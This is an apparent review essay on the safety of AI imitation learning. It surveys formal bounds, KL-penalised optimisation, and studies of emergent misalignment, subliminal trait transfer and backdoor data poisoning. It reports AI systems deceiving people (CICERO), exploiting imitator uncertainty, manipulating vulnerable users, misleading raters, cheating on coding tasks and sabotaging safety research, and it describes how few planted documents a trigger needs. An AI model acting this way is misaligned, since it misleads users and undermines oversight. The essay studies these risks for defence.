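David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "accomplish X" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". If every action a learner saw in some context happened to be the best possible one, it might learn the simpler idea. In a similar context later, it would pursue X by the most effective means available, which might include taking control of humanity. Cohen and Hutter replied that a predictor has to fit all of its data. A model in which people act like people almost everywhere, but plan perfectly in a few special contexts, is a complicated explanation of that data. They added that even very thorough human effort, such as agonising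 for hours over a paper's wording, looks nothing like seizing the world's resources to make sure the paper is good. This reply is convincing for a learner with broad training data, which would contain plenty of ordinary, imperfect effort.

Another of the six is Christiano's argument about the universal prior, in which agents inside a simulated universe manipulate a predictor's output. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction, these agents broadcast sequences that match human behaviour, then insert a well-timed mistake that serves their own ends. To match the data, the agents would have to pick our world from some range of important and exploitable worlds. Cohen and Hutter objected that a predictor could sample from that range directly, without the agents, which explains the same data more simply. They also argued that if the explanation with the agents were simpler, we should accept it as the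 explanation for our own lifetime of observations.

The remaining argument about fidelity is adapted from 2019 work on deceptive alignment by Evan Hubinger and others. Training might produce a network containing a goal-directed part, which Cohen and Hutter call a subagent. The subagent would make the network imitate well during training, so that training would leave the subagent's parameters alone, and would then pursue its own goal after release. Cohen and Hutter doubted that the subagent would ever form the beliefs it needs to do this, because nothing in its experience shows it affecting a world that lasts beyond the current computation. They also doubted that it could protect itself. Another part of the network must do the imitating, and the subagent's only useful job is to approve the result. A constant "yes" would do that job equally well, so training should gradually replace the subagent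 with one. They acknowledged that this is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on the network's architecture and is harder to apply if the same parameters serve both the subagent and the imitation.

### Fidelity limits harm and preserves it

Suppose that a learner and its source face the same mix of situations, and that for any event, the probability that the learner brings it about differs from the probability that the source does by at most ε. Statisticians call the smallest such ε the total variation distance between them. If the source manipulates the user with probability p, and the learner does so with probability q, then

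p − ε ≤ q ≤ p + ε.

For example, if the source manipulates people in 2% of conversations and ε is 0.5%, the learner does so in 1.5% to 2.5% of them. If the source never manipulates anyone, the learner does so in at most 0.5%. The inequality's upper bound is the case for imitation being safe, and its lower bound is the problem of malign data sources. With the source that manipulates people in 2% of conversations, reducing ε to 0.1% would only narrow the learner's range to between 1.9% and 2.1%. A learner that never manipulated anyone would differ from that source by at least 2%, so it would be a less accurate copy.

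A small ε is also harder to achieve than the example suggests, because it has to bound the difference over whole conversations. If the learner's probabilities for the next word are always within δ of the source's, its probabilities for a conversation of T words can differ from the source's by as much as Tδ. With δ at 0.0001 and a conversation of 1,000 words, ε could be as high as 10%.

Even when ε is small, the learner can also differ greatly from the source in rare situations. Suppose some phrase comes up in one conversation in 1,000. A learner with an ε of 0.1% could manipulate the user every time the phrase came up, even if the source never did. Someone who discovered the phrase could use it in every conversation. The old value of ε would no longer apply, because the developers measured it on conversations in which the phrase was rare.

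### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

The inequality assumes that the learner is already close to its source. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) examines how a learner could get that close when it can't start again after a mistake. Most theory in this area assumes that the environment resets. In the real world, one error can lead the learner into situations that its source never reached, where it is more likely to make further errors.

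Their imitator starts with a finite or countable set of policies that the demonstrator might be following, and gives each a positive prior weight. It updates these weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act, and ranks the policies by weight. A policy belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. The imitator takes each available action with the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives that action. With any remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

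Suppose the top set contains two policies, and the imitator has two possible actions. One policy gives the actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator takes the first action with probability 60% and the second with probability 10%, and asks for help the remaining 30% of the time. As it learns more about the demonstrator, the policies in the top set disagree less, and the imitator asks for help less often.

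All of the results assume that the demonstrator's true policy is in the original set. Write w for its prior weight, |A| for the number of actions, and θₜ for the probability of asking at step t. The expected total of θₜ³ over the imitator's whole lifetime is at most

s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

Because this total is finite, the imitator may never stop querying the demonstrator, but it must query less and less often. The true policy stays in the top set at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. If it does, and α is smaller than w, the imitator's choices converge to the demonstrator's.

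The main theorem concerns a bad event B that might happen within the first t steps. It also assumes that the environment and the demonstrator are "fair", which means that they respond to the actions taken and not to who chose them. Let p be the probability of B if the demonstrator acts the whole time. When the imitator runs instead, the probability that B happens and the true policy stays in the top set throughout is at most

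t²s / [log(t²s / 27p) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3))]³.

This limit approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, a prior weight of 0.1, an α of 0.01 and 100 steps, the limit is above 1, and so rules nothing out, unless p is below about 10⁻⁷⁴⁴⁶. The theorem proves that an imitator can keep sufficiently unlikely events unlikely without resets, but it doesn't give developers a number they could rely on. The assumption about the true policy is also demanding, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that it is often unrealistic.

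The imitator can do much better in practice than the formula guarantees. In a toy example, a travel agency employee recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if it becomes clear that the recommendations don't match their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million possible policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with about three-eighths of the steps calling for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left.

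None of this requires the demonstrator to be honest. Suppose the employee steers one client towards restaurants that pay her a commission. The imitator will learn to do the same, and whenever it is unsure, it will ask her. The theorem only limits the probability of events that would be very unlikely with her in charge, so it doesn't limit the steering, which she already does.

### More conversations and identical copies

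A learner that manipulates people at no higher a rate than its source can still do more harm in total, because it can talk to more people. A salesman who manipulates one customer in 1,000, and serves 1,000 customers a year, manipulates about one person a year. A system that copies him perfectly and holds a million conversations manipulates about 1,000. The increase comes from conversations that wouldn't otherwise have taken place, or would have been with someone more honest. If the system only replaced salesmen who were just as manipulative, the total would stay the same.

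Copies of a system can also fail together. Suppose a fraudulent message has a 1% chance of corrupting any given adviser. If 1,000 human advisers receive it and respond independently, about ten will be corrupted, and the other 990 might notice. If 1,000 copies of a single system all respond in the same way, there is a 99% chance that the message corrupts none of them and a 1% chance that it corrupts them all. The average is still ten, and each copy alone is as reliable as a human adviser, so the inequality for a single conversation can't show the difference.

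An attacker can improve on those odds by testing messages on a private copy first. If each message has an independent 1% chance of working, 100 attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of finding one that works, which they can then send to every other copy. Copies that vary their responses at random are somewhat better protected, especially if the system learned from many people with different weaknesses.

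### Choosing the outputs that people prefer

Developers rarely use an imitator's outputs just as they come. One way to improve them is to generate several answers and keep the one that an evaluator rates highest. Suppose that 1% of the imitator's answers are manipulative, and that the evaluator always prefers a manipulative answer to an honest one. The best of n answers is manipulative whenever at least one of them is, which has probability

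1 − 0.99ⁿ.

With 16 answers this is about 15%, and with 100 it is about 63%. The imitator itself hasn't changed.

The result depends on the evaluator. An evaluator who always recognised and rejected manipulation would let a manipulative answer through only if all n answers were manipulative, which with two answers would happen once in 10,000 times. If the evaluator's preferences were unrelated to manipulation, the rate would stay at 1%. Selection therefore makes a malign source safer or more dangerous depending on whether the evaluator can tell its good outputs from its bad ones, and a source counts as malign only if users find that difficult.

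Reinforcement learning on human ratings applies similar pressure by changing the model's parameters. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the imitator they started with. They measure the distance by the KL divergence: for each output of the new model, take the logarithm of the new model's probability divided by the imitator's, then average over the new model's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If π₀(y) is the probability that the imitator produces output y, R(y) is the reward for y and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy for this objective is

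π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* derives the formula and describes it as preserving the imitator's policy while tilting it towards reward.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reaches the same formula by treating the imitator as a prior belief and the reward as evidence.

Suppose again that 1% of the imitator's outputs are manipulative, and that these earn one point more than the rest. With β equal to 1, the odds of manipulation rise by a factor of e (about 2.7), which raises the rate to about 2.7%. With β equal to 0.2, the factor is e⁵ (about 148), and the rate reaches 60%. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* shows, the optimum only reweights what the imitator already does, so an output with zero probability stays at zero. But imitating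 a manipulative source already gives manipulative outputs a probability above zero.

### Optimising close to an imitator

A penalty for diverging from the imitator may fail even when the source is trustworthy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to an imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the person it imitates. Suppose a person never takes some action, but the imitator can't be certain of this and gives the action a probability of one in a million. A new policy with the same probabilities as the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator, but an infinite KL divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

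They then showed how an optimiser could exploit the imitator's uncertainty. Their imitator is an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event happens, and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. Both fit the past data equally well, so if the second hypothesis's program is Δ bits longer, it gets at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.

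An agent under a KL constraint can therefore wait for the event and then switch to pursuing reward, which increases its KL divergence by roughly Δ bits. The increase is small if both the event and the reward are simple to describe. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep happening. The proof relies on an idealised predictor that nobody could build, so it is a warning about increasingly careful predictors, not a description of any current model.

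Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. An agent based on Mixtral played a teacher talking to a student, also played by Mixtral, and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were. They limited how far the agent could depart from the original model over a whole conversation, to 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring model rated its empty replies as neutral, which earned half of the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards silence with moderate success.

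The agent used most of its allowance at the start of a conversation, because once both sides had fallen silent, the original model also predicted more silence. A 10-nat limit lets the agent always do something that the original model does in about one of every 22,000 conversations. The researchers thought it implausible that even that small a share of the training conversations featured a teacher who kept answering a student with silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it picked the original model's over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. The experiment involved only a handful of training runs, and the harm came from a poor reward, not from a manipulative source. But a manipulative habit that appears in 1% of a source's outputs would take only 4.6 nats to make universal, well within either limit.

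Limiting the total variation distance, the ε of the earlier inequality, works even worse. Cohen and colleagues proved that an optimiser under that limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its reward, even if it starts from a perfect copy of a trusted person. With an ε of 1%, it could give a 1% probability to something that person would never do.

As a remedy, they proposed measuring the distance from the cautious imitator that asks for help. That imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, as long as the true policy stays in its top set. Any policy close to the imitator is therefore at least as close to the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Even a perfect version would protect only against actions that the demonstrator never takes, so if the demonstrator occasionally manipulates people, an optimiser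 could still amplify that manipulation.

### When a predictor infers a malign author

A model trained on human text may also produce malign text that no person wrote or would write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of what appears in its training data, much as another model might predict what a camera will show. On this view, a prompt is evidence the model has to use to estimate what sort of author, in what sort of world, would have written the document's opening, so that it can continue the document well.

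They illustrated this by giving GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that there was no single solution. When they changed the title to present the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. Users can apparently get more ambitious work by describing a more capable author.

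The danger is that the most capable author who fits the description may not be human. A full solution to alignment is very unlikely to appear today, so a model asked to continue a document containing one might infer that something strange had happened, such as a malign superintelligence deceiving everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model assigns a probability of one in a billion to humans writing such a document, one in a million to a malign AI already existing, and one in a hundred to that AI writing the document if it exists. The combined probability for the AI is one in 100 million, ten times the probability for humans, so the model should put the probability of a malign author at about 91%.

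The conclusion depends on how probable the other explanations are. Hubinger and colleagues noted that the model might instead infer a world in which alignment research is further along. If that explanation had a combined probability of one in ten million, the probability of a malign author would fall to about 9%. Users can supply evidence that the author is human, such as a reliable date and web address, or endorsements from known researchers. Hubinger and colleagues recommended asking for the work of humans in a world without advanced AI, and considered it highly unsafe to ask a model to predict another AI system.

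Cohen and Hutter discussed a related argument drawn from a story by Gwern Branwen. In the story, a text imitator comes to treat its own recent actions as the opening of a tale about a superintelligence, and continues the tale until it takes over the world. They replied that the author of such a tale would be human, and that a human can describe a character taking over a fictional world but can't write a plan that would work in the real one.

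This reply is persuasive when the model predicts fiction, but it doesn't cover a model that infers a real AI author. Such a model would still need to be able to work out what a superintelligence would write. Hubinger and colleagues argued that a model that couldn't do this still wouldn't be trustworthy, just as a person doing their best to mimic a malign superintelligence wouldn't be. The ε inequality provides little assurance in either case, because developers measure fidelity on ordinary text and the trouble comes from prompts unlike it.

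### Whether a predictor resembles the people it predicts

A system can predict people without thinking as they do, but the safety argument treats an imitator as a person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argued that if a system can simulate a human working out how to achieve a goal, the ability to work that out must exist somewhere inside it. In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, that part of the system would discover that the best way to achieve its goals is to gain control over humans.

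They replied that producing a plan is different from carrying it out. To predict how someone will set up a computer factory, a system might work out which emails the person should send and which payments they should make. The plan has no effect unless something sends the emails and makes the payments. They also argued that predicting people requires planning as people do, competently but a bit lazily, without using every available resource.

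Yudkowsky made an older argument that a good predictor may have to decide what to think about, and that a part making those decisions might seek more resources in order to predict accurately. Cohen and Hutter answered that this part would only ever have seen its decisions affect the computation around it. The simplest account of its influence would be that it ends when the computation does, so the part would have no reason to think it could affect the outside world.

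The difference between predicting a swindler and being one may not matter to the victim. If a company emails its clients what a model predicts a swindler would write, the clients lose their money just as they would to a real swindler. The difference matters more to the developer, because a model that has learned to predict both swindlers and honest advisers might predict an honest adviser when someone asks it to, whereas a real swindler is harder to redirect.

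Good prediction doesn't guarantee a good imitation either. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that on three tasks Centaur, a model of human behaviour in psychological experiments, predicted people's choices accurately but generated behaviour that differed systematically from theirs. One possible reason is that a model predicting a person's next choice is given that person's earlier choices, whereas a model acting alone has to continue from its own earlier choices, including any mistakes.

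Current chat models are also easy to tell apart from the people they imitate. In *MIMESIS* (2026), frontier models played human users in conversations and scored between 3.8 and 3.9 out of 5 for similarity of writing style. A judge could still distinguish their conversations from real ones, with an accuracy of about 92% for Claude Opus 5 and 99% for GPT-5.5. The judge found it harder to identify conversations by MIMESIS, a model built to simulate users, though its style score was lower. Cohen and Hutter's premise of good imitation therefore doesn't yet hold for the models that most people use. The result doesn't show that a dedicated imitator must fail, because the frontier models were trained to be assistants.

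## Evidence from trained models

### A Diplomacy player that learned from liars

CICERO, an AI system that Meta presented in 2022, was meant to learn to play Diplomacy from people who lie, but without picking up their lying. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Players don't have to keep their promises, and good players break some of them. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* describes the system, whose language model Meta's researchers trained on messages from about 40,000 online games. Those messages contained both skilled deception and skilled cooperation.

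To keep CICERO honest, the researchers tied its messages to its plans. A planning module chose moves for CICERO and for the player it was talking to, and the language model wrote a message to fit those moves. For part of the training, the researchers used only data they considered truthful. A promise of support was therefore supposed to reflect CICERO's plan at that moment. The system also discarded messages that its planning module predicted would weaken its position, such as a warning to someone it was about to attack. This filter went beyond imitating people because it selected messages by their effect on other players.

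CICERO played 40 games in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues reported in *AI Deception* (2024) that it had also deceived people. Playing as France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, after a fault took it offline for ten minutes, it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

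The girlfriend excuse served no plan and was probably an imitation of what people write in such games. The broken promises may instead have come from the planner revising its moves, so that a promise could be true when CICERO made it and false a turn later. That explanation doesn't fit the trick on England, where CICERO had already agreed to the attack. Nobody trained a second CICERO on honest players only, so we can't tell from the transcripts how much of the deception came from the human messages and how much from the planner. CICERO had picked up some of the players' behaviour, but it wasn't working for any of them, and its goal of winning came from the objective that Meta gave the planner.

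A learner can take on more than individual behaviours. Suppose a developer trains a model on a swindler's letters. The model might learn one trick, such as inventing a deadline. It might become dishonest in general, even on subjects the letters don't cover. Or it might adopt the swindler's aim and find new ways to move clients' money into his account. Adopting the aim would be the most dangerous outcome, because the model could then produce harmful behaviour that appears nowhere in the letters and that nobody thought to test for.

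### When narrow examples change general behaviour

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes an example of the general kind of change. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, by giving it a short extra round of training on 6,000 programming exchanges in which the assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The misaligned answers included praise for Nazis and advice that could get the user killed.

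Models trained on two comparison datasets showed no similar effect. One dataset contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure code, but requested by the user for a security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to change a model's general behaviour. The change depended on the assistant appearing to deceive the user.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to other subjects. They generated 6,000 questions on each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Every incorrect dataset made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and none of the correct ones did. A model trained only on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning with a grader that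 rewarded wrong answers also produced misalignment. Since a grader supplies only a score, the model had no malicious text to copy, which suggests that the disposition was already available inside it.

Wang and colleagues looked for that disposition with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into separate features. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, the model learned how such characters talk from its pretraining text, and the narrow examples made it act like one.

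Owain Evans, who worked on the original study, gave a similar explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026). An assistant that sabotages code but is kind and honest about everything else would be a very strange character, and pretraining text contains few like it. A character who is bad in many ways is more familiar, so it is an easier way for the model to fit the examples. Evans added that researchers don't have a full explanation, because neural networks can also learn very specific habits without generalising them.

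Later replications found a weaker and less consistent effect. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment in only two of 12 open-weight models, and Dickson found misalignment rates well under 1% in another group. Dickson's models also became slightly misaligned when trained on the insecure code with an educational purpose, so an educational purpose doesn't always prevent the effect.

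The largest comparison so far covers eight open-weight models and 13 datasets. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. They compared each model with its original version. If r is the rate of some behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

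Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

The result is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model always misbehaves. The average over behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. In a comparison on 12 of the datasets, models trained on good answers to the same questions hardly changed.

Deception was the most consistent shift, at 0.33 or more in seven of the eight models. Those figures should be read with care because the models already deceived often before fine-tuning. A model that started at 50% would end at about 71% after a shift of 0.425. Domingues and colleagues also found that the eight original questions can miss a lot. Insecure code produced an average rate of zero on those questions, although discriminatory answers rose by 0.18 on their scale. Some of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability, and the near-zero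 result for Qwen3.8-27B may be due to its unusual architecture, much of which the fine-tuning method didn't reach. Each model was also fine-tuned only once per dataset.

These studies support the idea of a general disposition that varies greatly between models. In most of the experiments, another model had written the examples on request, so they did not need to come from anyone with a plan.

### Filtering, reframing and correcting the examples

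Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data to see how thoroughly developers would have to filter out bad examples to prevent misalignment. It appeared when about 25% of the health advice was wrong or about 75% of the code was insecure. The researchers warned against treating these figures as safe limits. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, even though the ordinary test still detected no misalignment. Developers could therefore use such a feature as an early warning, although they would need to find it first, and the researchers found this one by studying a kind of misbehaviour they already knew about.

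Filtering examples one at a time also fails if each is harmless and the damage comes from the combination. In the interview with Qureshi, Evans described training a model on 90 facts about one person's tastes, such as a favourite soup and a liking for Wagner. The facts matched Hitler's biography, though none of them identified him on its own. After training, the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, which the researchers had kept out of the training data.

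Another defence is to change how the examples are framed, as the security class did in Betley's comparison. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Their model learned to cheat on coding tasks, then became deceptive elsewhere and tried to sabotage safety research. When the training instructions permitted cheating, the model still cheated, but its broader misalignment fell by 75–90%. With permission, cheating was weaker evidence of a bad character.

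Correcting a model afterwards looks even easier. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code on 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5%.

Such scores may overstate how aligned a model is. Evans told Qureshi that his team had tried corrective training, innocent framing, and diluting bad data with good data. All three made models look almost entirely aligned on ordinary tests, but the misalignment often came back when a prompt resembled the original training data. In one dataset, only the seafood recipes contained harmful ingredients. A model trained on it gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

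### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning can carry a model's traits past a filter. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained something other than numbers, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Students trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers showed no such change. When the teacher was misaligned, its students gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

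The effect failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason. In simplified form, let Δ be a small change to the parameters that gives the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some data respond to changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ. If a student starts from the original parameters and takes one training step of size η to reduce that difference, its parameters move by about

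ηJᵀJΔ.

The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the data are about. A student with a different base model has a different J, so overlap isn't guaranteed.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a teacher can pass a preference to a student without sharing a base model, which had seemed necessary, although sharing one helps a great deal. They varied the starting parameters, the order of the pretraining data, model size and architecture. When teacher and student were the same small model, the student developed a stronger preference than every control student in 97% of runs, and in those runs the preference typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting parameters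 and data order, the student beat every control in only 19% of runs, and the typical rise was 0.8 points. Transfer between different models is usually weak but can be strong, as the largest rise was 61 points. The strongest cases often followed long training that also made the student worse at predicting text.

Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one from training, but in only 13% without it, close to the 9% before training. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the parameters of a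 160-million-parameter model. LoRA therefore can't be essential, though it may matter more in the larger models that Nief and colleagues used.

A likely mechanism is that the student copies a direction in the teacher's internal activity. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the average shift in the teacher's activity caused by an instruction to love an animal. After training, the student's activity had shifted in nearly the same direction. When they undid that part of the shift, more than half of the student's new preference disappeared. The mechanism also helps predict which traits students will acquire. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the direction to the original model didn't change its preferences, and students didn't learn to prefer those animals either.

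A student model may learn less of its teacher's preferences than its answers suggest. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers that loved cats with teachers that hated them. Students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of answers, compared with 39% for students of the cat-hating teachers and 8% for the original model. The students had mostly picked up the topic of cats, not the teacher's attitude to them. The attitude did carry over for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time if their teacher loved it and only 3% if their teacher hated it. Earlier studies of preferences used only teachers that liked the trait, so they couldn't show whether students had learned a preference or just a tendency to mention the topic.

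Misalignment is a general disposition, so its transfer between models is harder to explain as a preoccupation with a topic. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment passes from a teacher model to a student even when the student writes the training text and the teacher only scores each word. The teacher determined which tasks and subjects the misalignment affected most, and the data determined how much of it the student inherited.

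Filtering the text can't solve this problem, because the experiments already use filtered text. Tang and colleagues also removed animal names from the word probabilities that the student learned from. This greatly reduced the transfer but did not end it when teacher and student were the same model. Using a different base model for the student should help, but the developer would lose whatever made the teacher's own model attractive.

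Looking inside the student is more promising. Amjith and colleagues compared its parameters before and after training and checked which words the change made more likely. This identified the trait of nearly every student without the training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes another method, which looks for a change that training consistently produces across different datasets. Its proof fails if a student needs the trait to perform the skill it is learning, because the method would then mix the two. The paper discounts this case, since a taste for owls or a tendency to flatter isn't needed for the skills that developers usually want to copy. But it may be the normal case with a malign data source. For example, a model that learns to sell from a manipulative salesman can't easily separate his skill from his manipulation.

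### How many tampered documents are enough

Developers collect pretraining text from the open web, where outsiders can plant bad documents, so it matters how many documents an attack would need. Researchers used to express this as a percentage of the training data. Since larger models learn from more text, this implied that attacking them would take an impractical number of documents.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. For comparison, they measured how coherent the same model's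 output was without the phrase.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The models still wrote normally when the phrase was absent. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the clean documents were about as long as the planted ones, a reader picking documents at random would have to look through more than 600,000, on average, to find a planted one.

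They also fine-tuned an existing model to answer harmful requests when a phrase was present and refuse them otherwise. Success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Defenders have some advantages. Attackers have to plant their documents first, and developers can then inspect both the data and the finished model. A filter that removed 60% of the planted documents would reduce 250 to 100, which was too few for the attack to work in the experiments, although attackers could respond by planting more. In a separate test where the phrase made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and they described earlier evidence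 on this as inconclusive.

Each model learned a single behaviour that the researchers had chosen in advance. An attacker using this method doesn't need the model to share any of their aims, because the trigger phrase lets them decide when the behaviour appears. The study tested only simple behaviours, and it is still unknown whether a subtle habit, such as slanting financial advice, would take more documents to teach.

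### Texts about misbehaving AIs

Pretraining text also contains many descriptions of AI systems, including research papers on how AI might deceive people and discussions of films about murderous computers. Some researchers worry that a model trained on these texts will behave as they lead it to expect when it plays the part of an AI assistant.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI by discarding about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them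 misaligned.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices on both sets of questions, which suggests that the ordinary text had an effect. Adding more stories about bad AIs had an effect only where the scenarios resembled the stories. The good examples had a much larger effect and carried over to other scenarios. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model learns more from reading about an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it than from reading nothing on the subject. Adding good examples therefore worked better as a defence than filtering, though it lowered scores on tests of general ability by two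 to four percentage points.

Some of the difference lasted through later training. When the researchers prompted the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. The model trained with extra bad examples also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, possibly because later training can correct a behaviour more easily when the model represents it clearly. But bad examples had a lasting effect in some versions where the researchers added them late in pretraining. The good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

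These models took on a disposition, or at least an expectation about how an AI assistant behaves. The evidence comes only from small models choosing between two written options, and each version was trained only once. In most cases the source wasn't malign, since novelists want to entertain and safety researchers write about deceptive AI to prevent it. Their texts can make a model worse even though nobody selected those texts to harm its users.

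### Learning to please the people who judge

In the experiments so far, the learner took something harmful from its examples. Training on human approval can produce manipulation even if nobody demonstrates it, because people sometimes reward it by mistake, and training then makes it more common. (Raters may also give false ratings on purpose, which is a different problem.)

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) compares a model before and after training on human approval. The tasks were programming and answering questions about long passages, and people had between three and ten minutes to judge whether the model's answers were correct. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 points on the programs. The researchers also tried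 a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked on models with deliberately planted deception but failed on these models, where the misleading behaviour was unintended.

Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. Some of these users were easy to manipulate and rewarded the chatbots for manipulating them. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly, so the manipulation would barely show up in an average over all users. Using another model to filter out manipulative conversations helped in some settings, but in others it taught the chatbots subtler manipulation that the filtering model missed.

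A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release specifically measured flattery.

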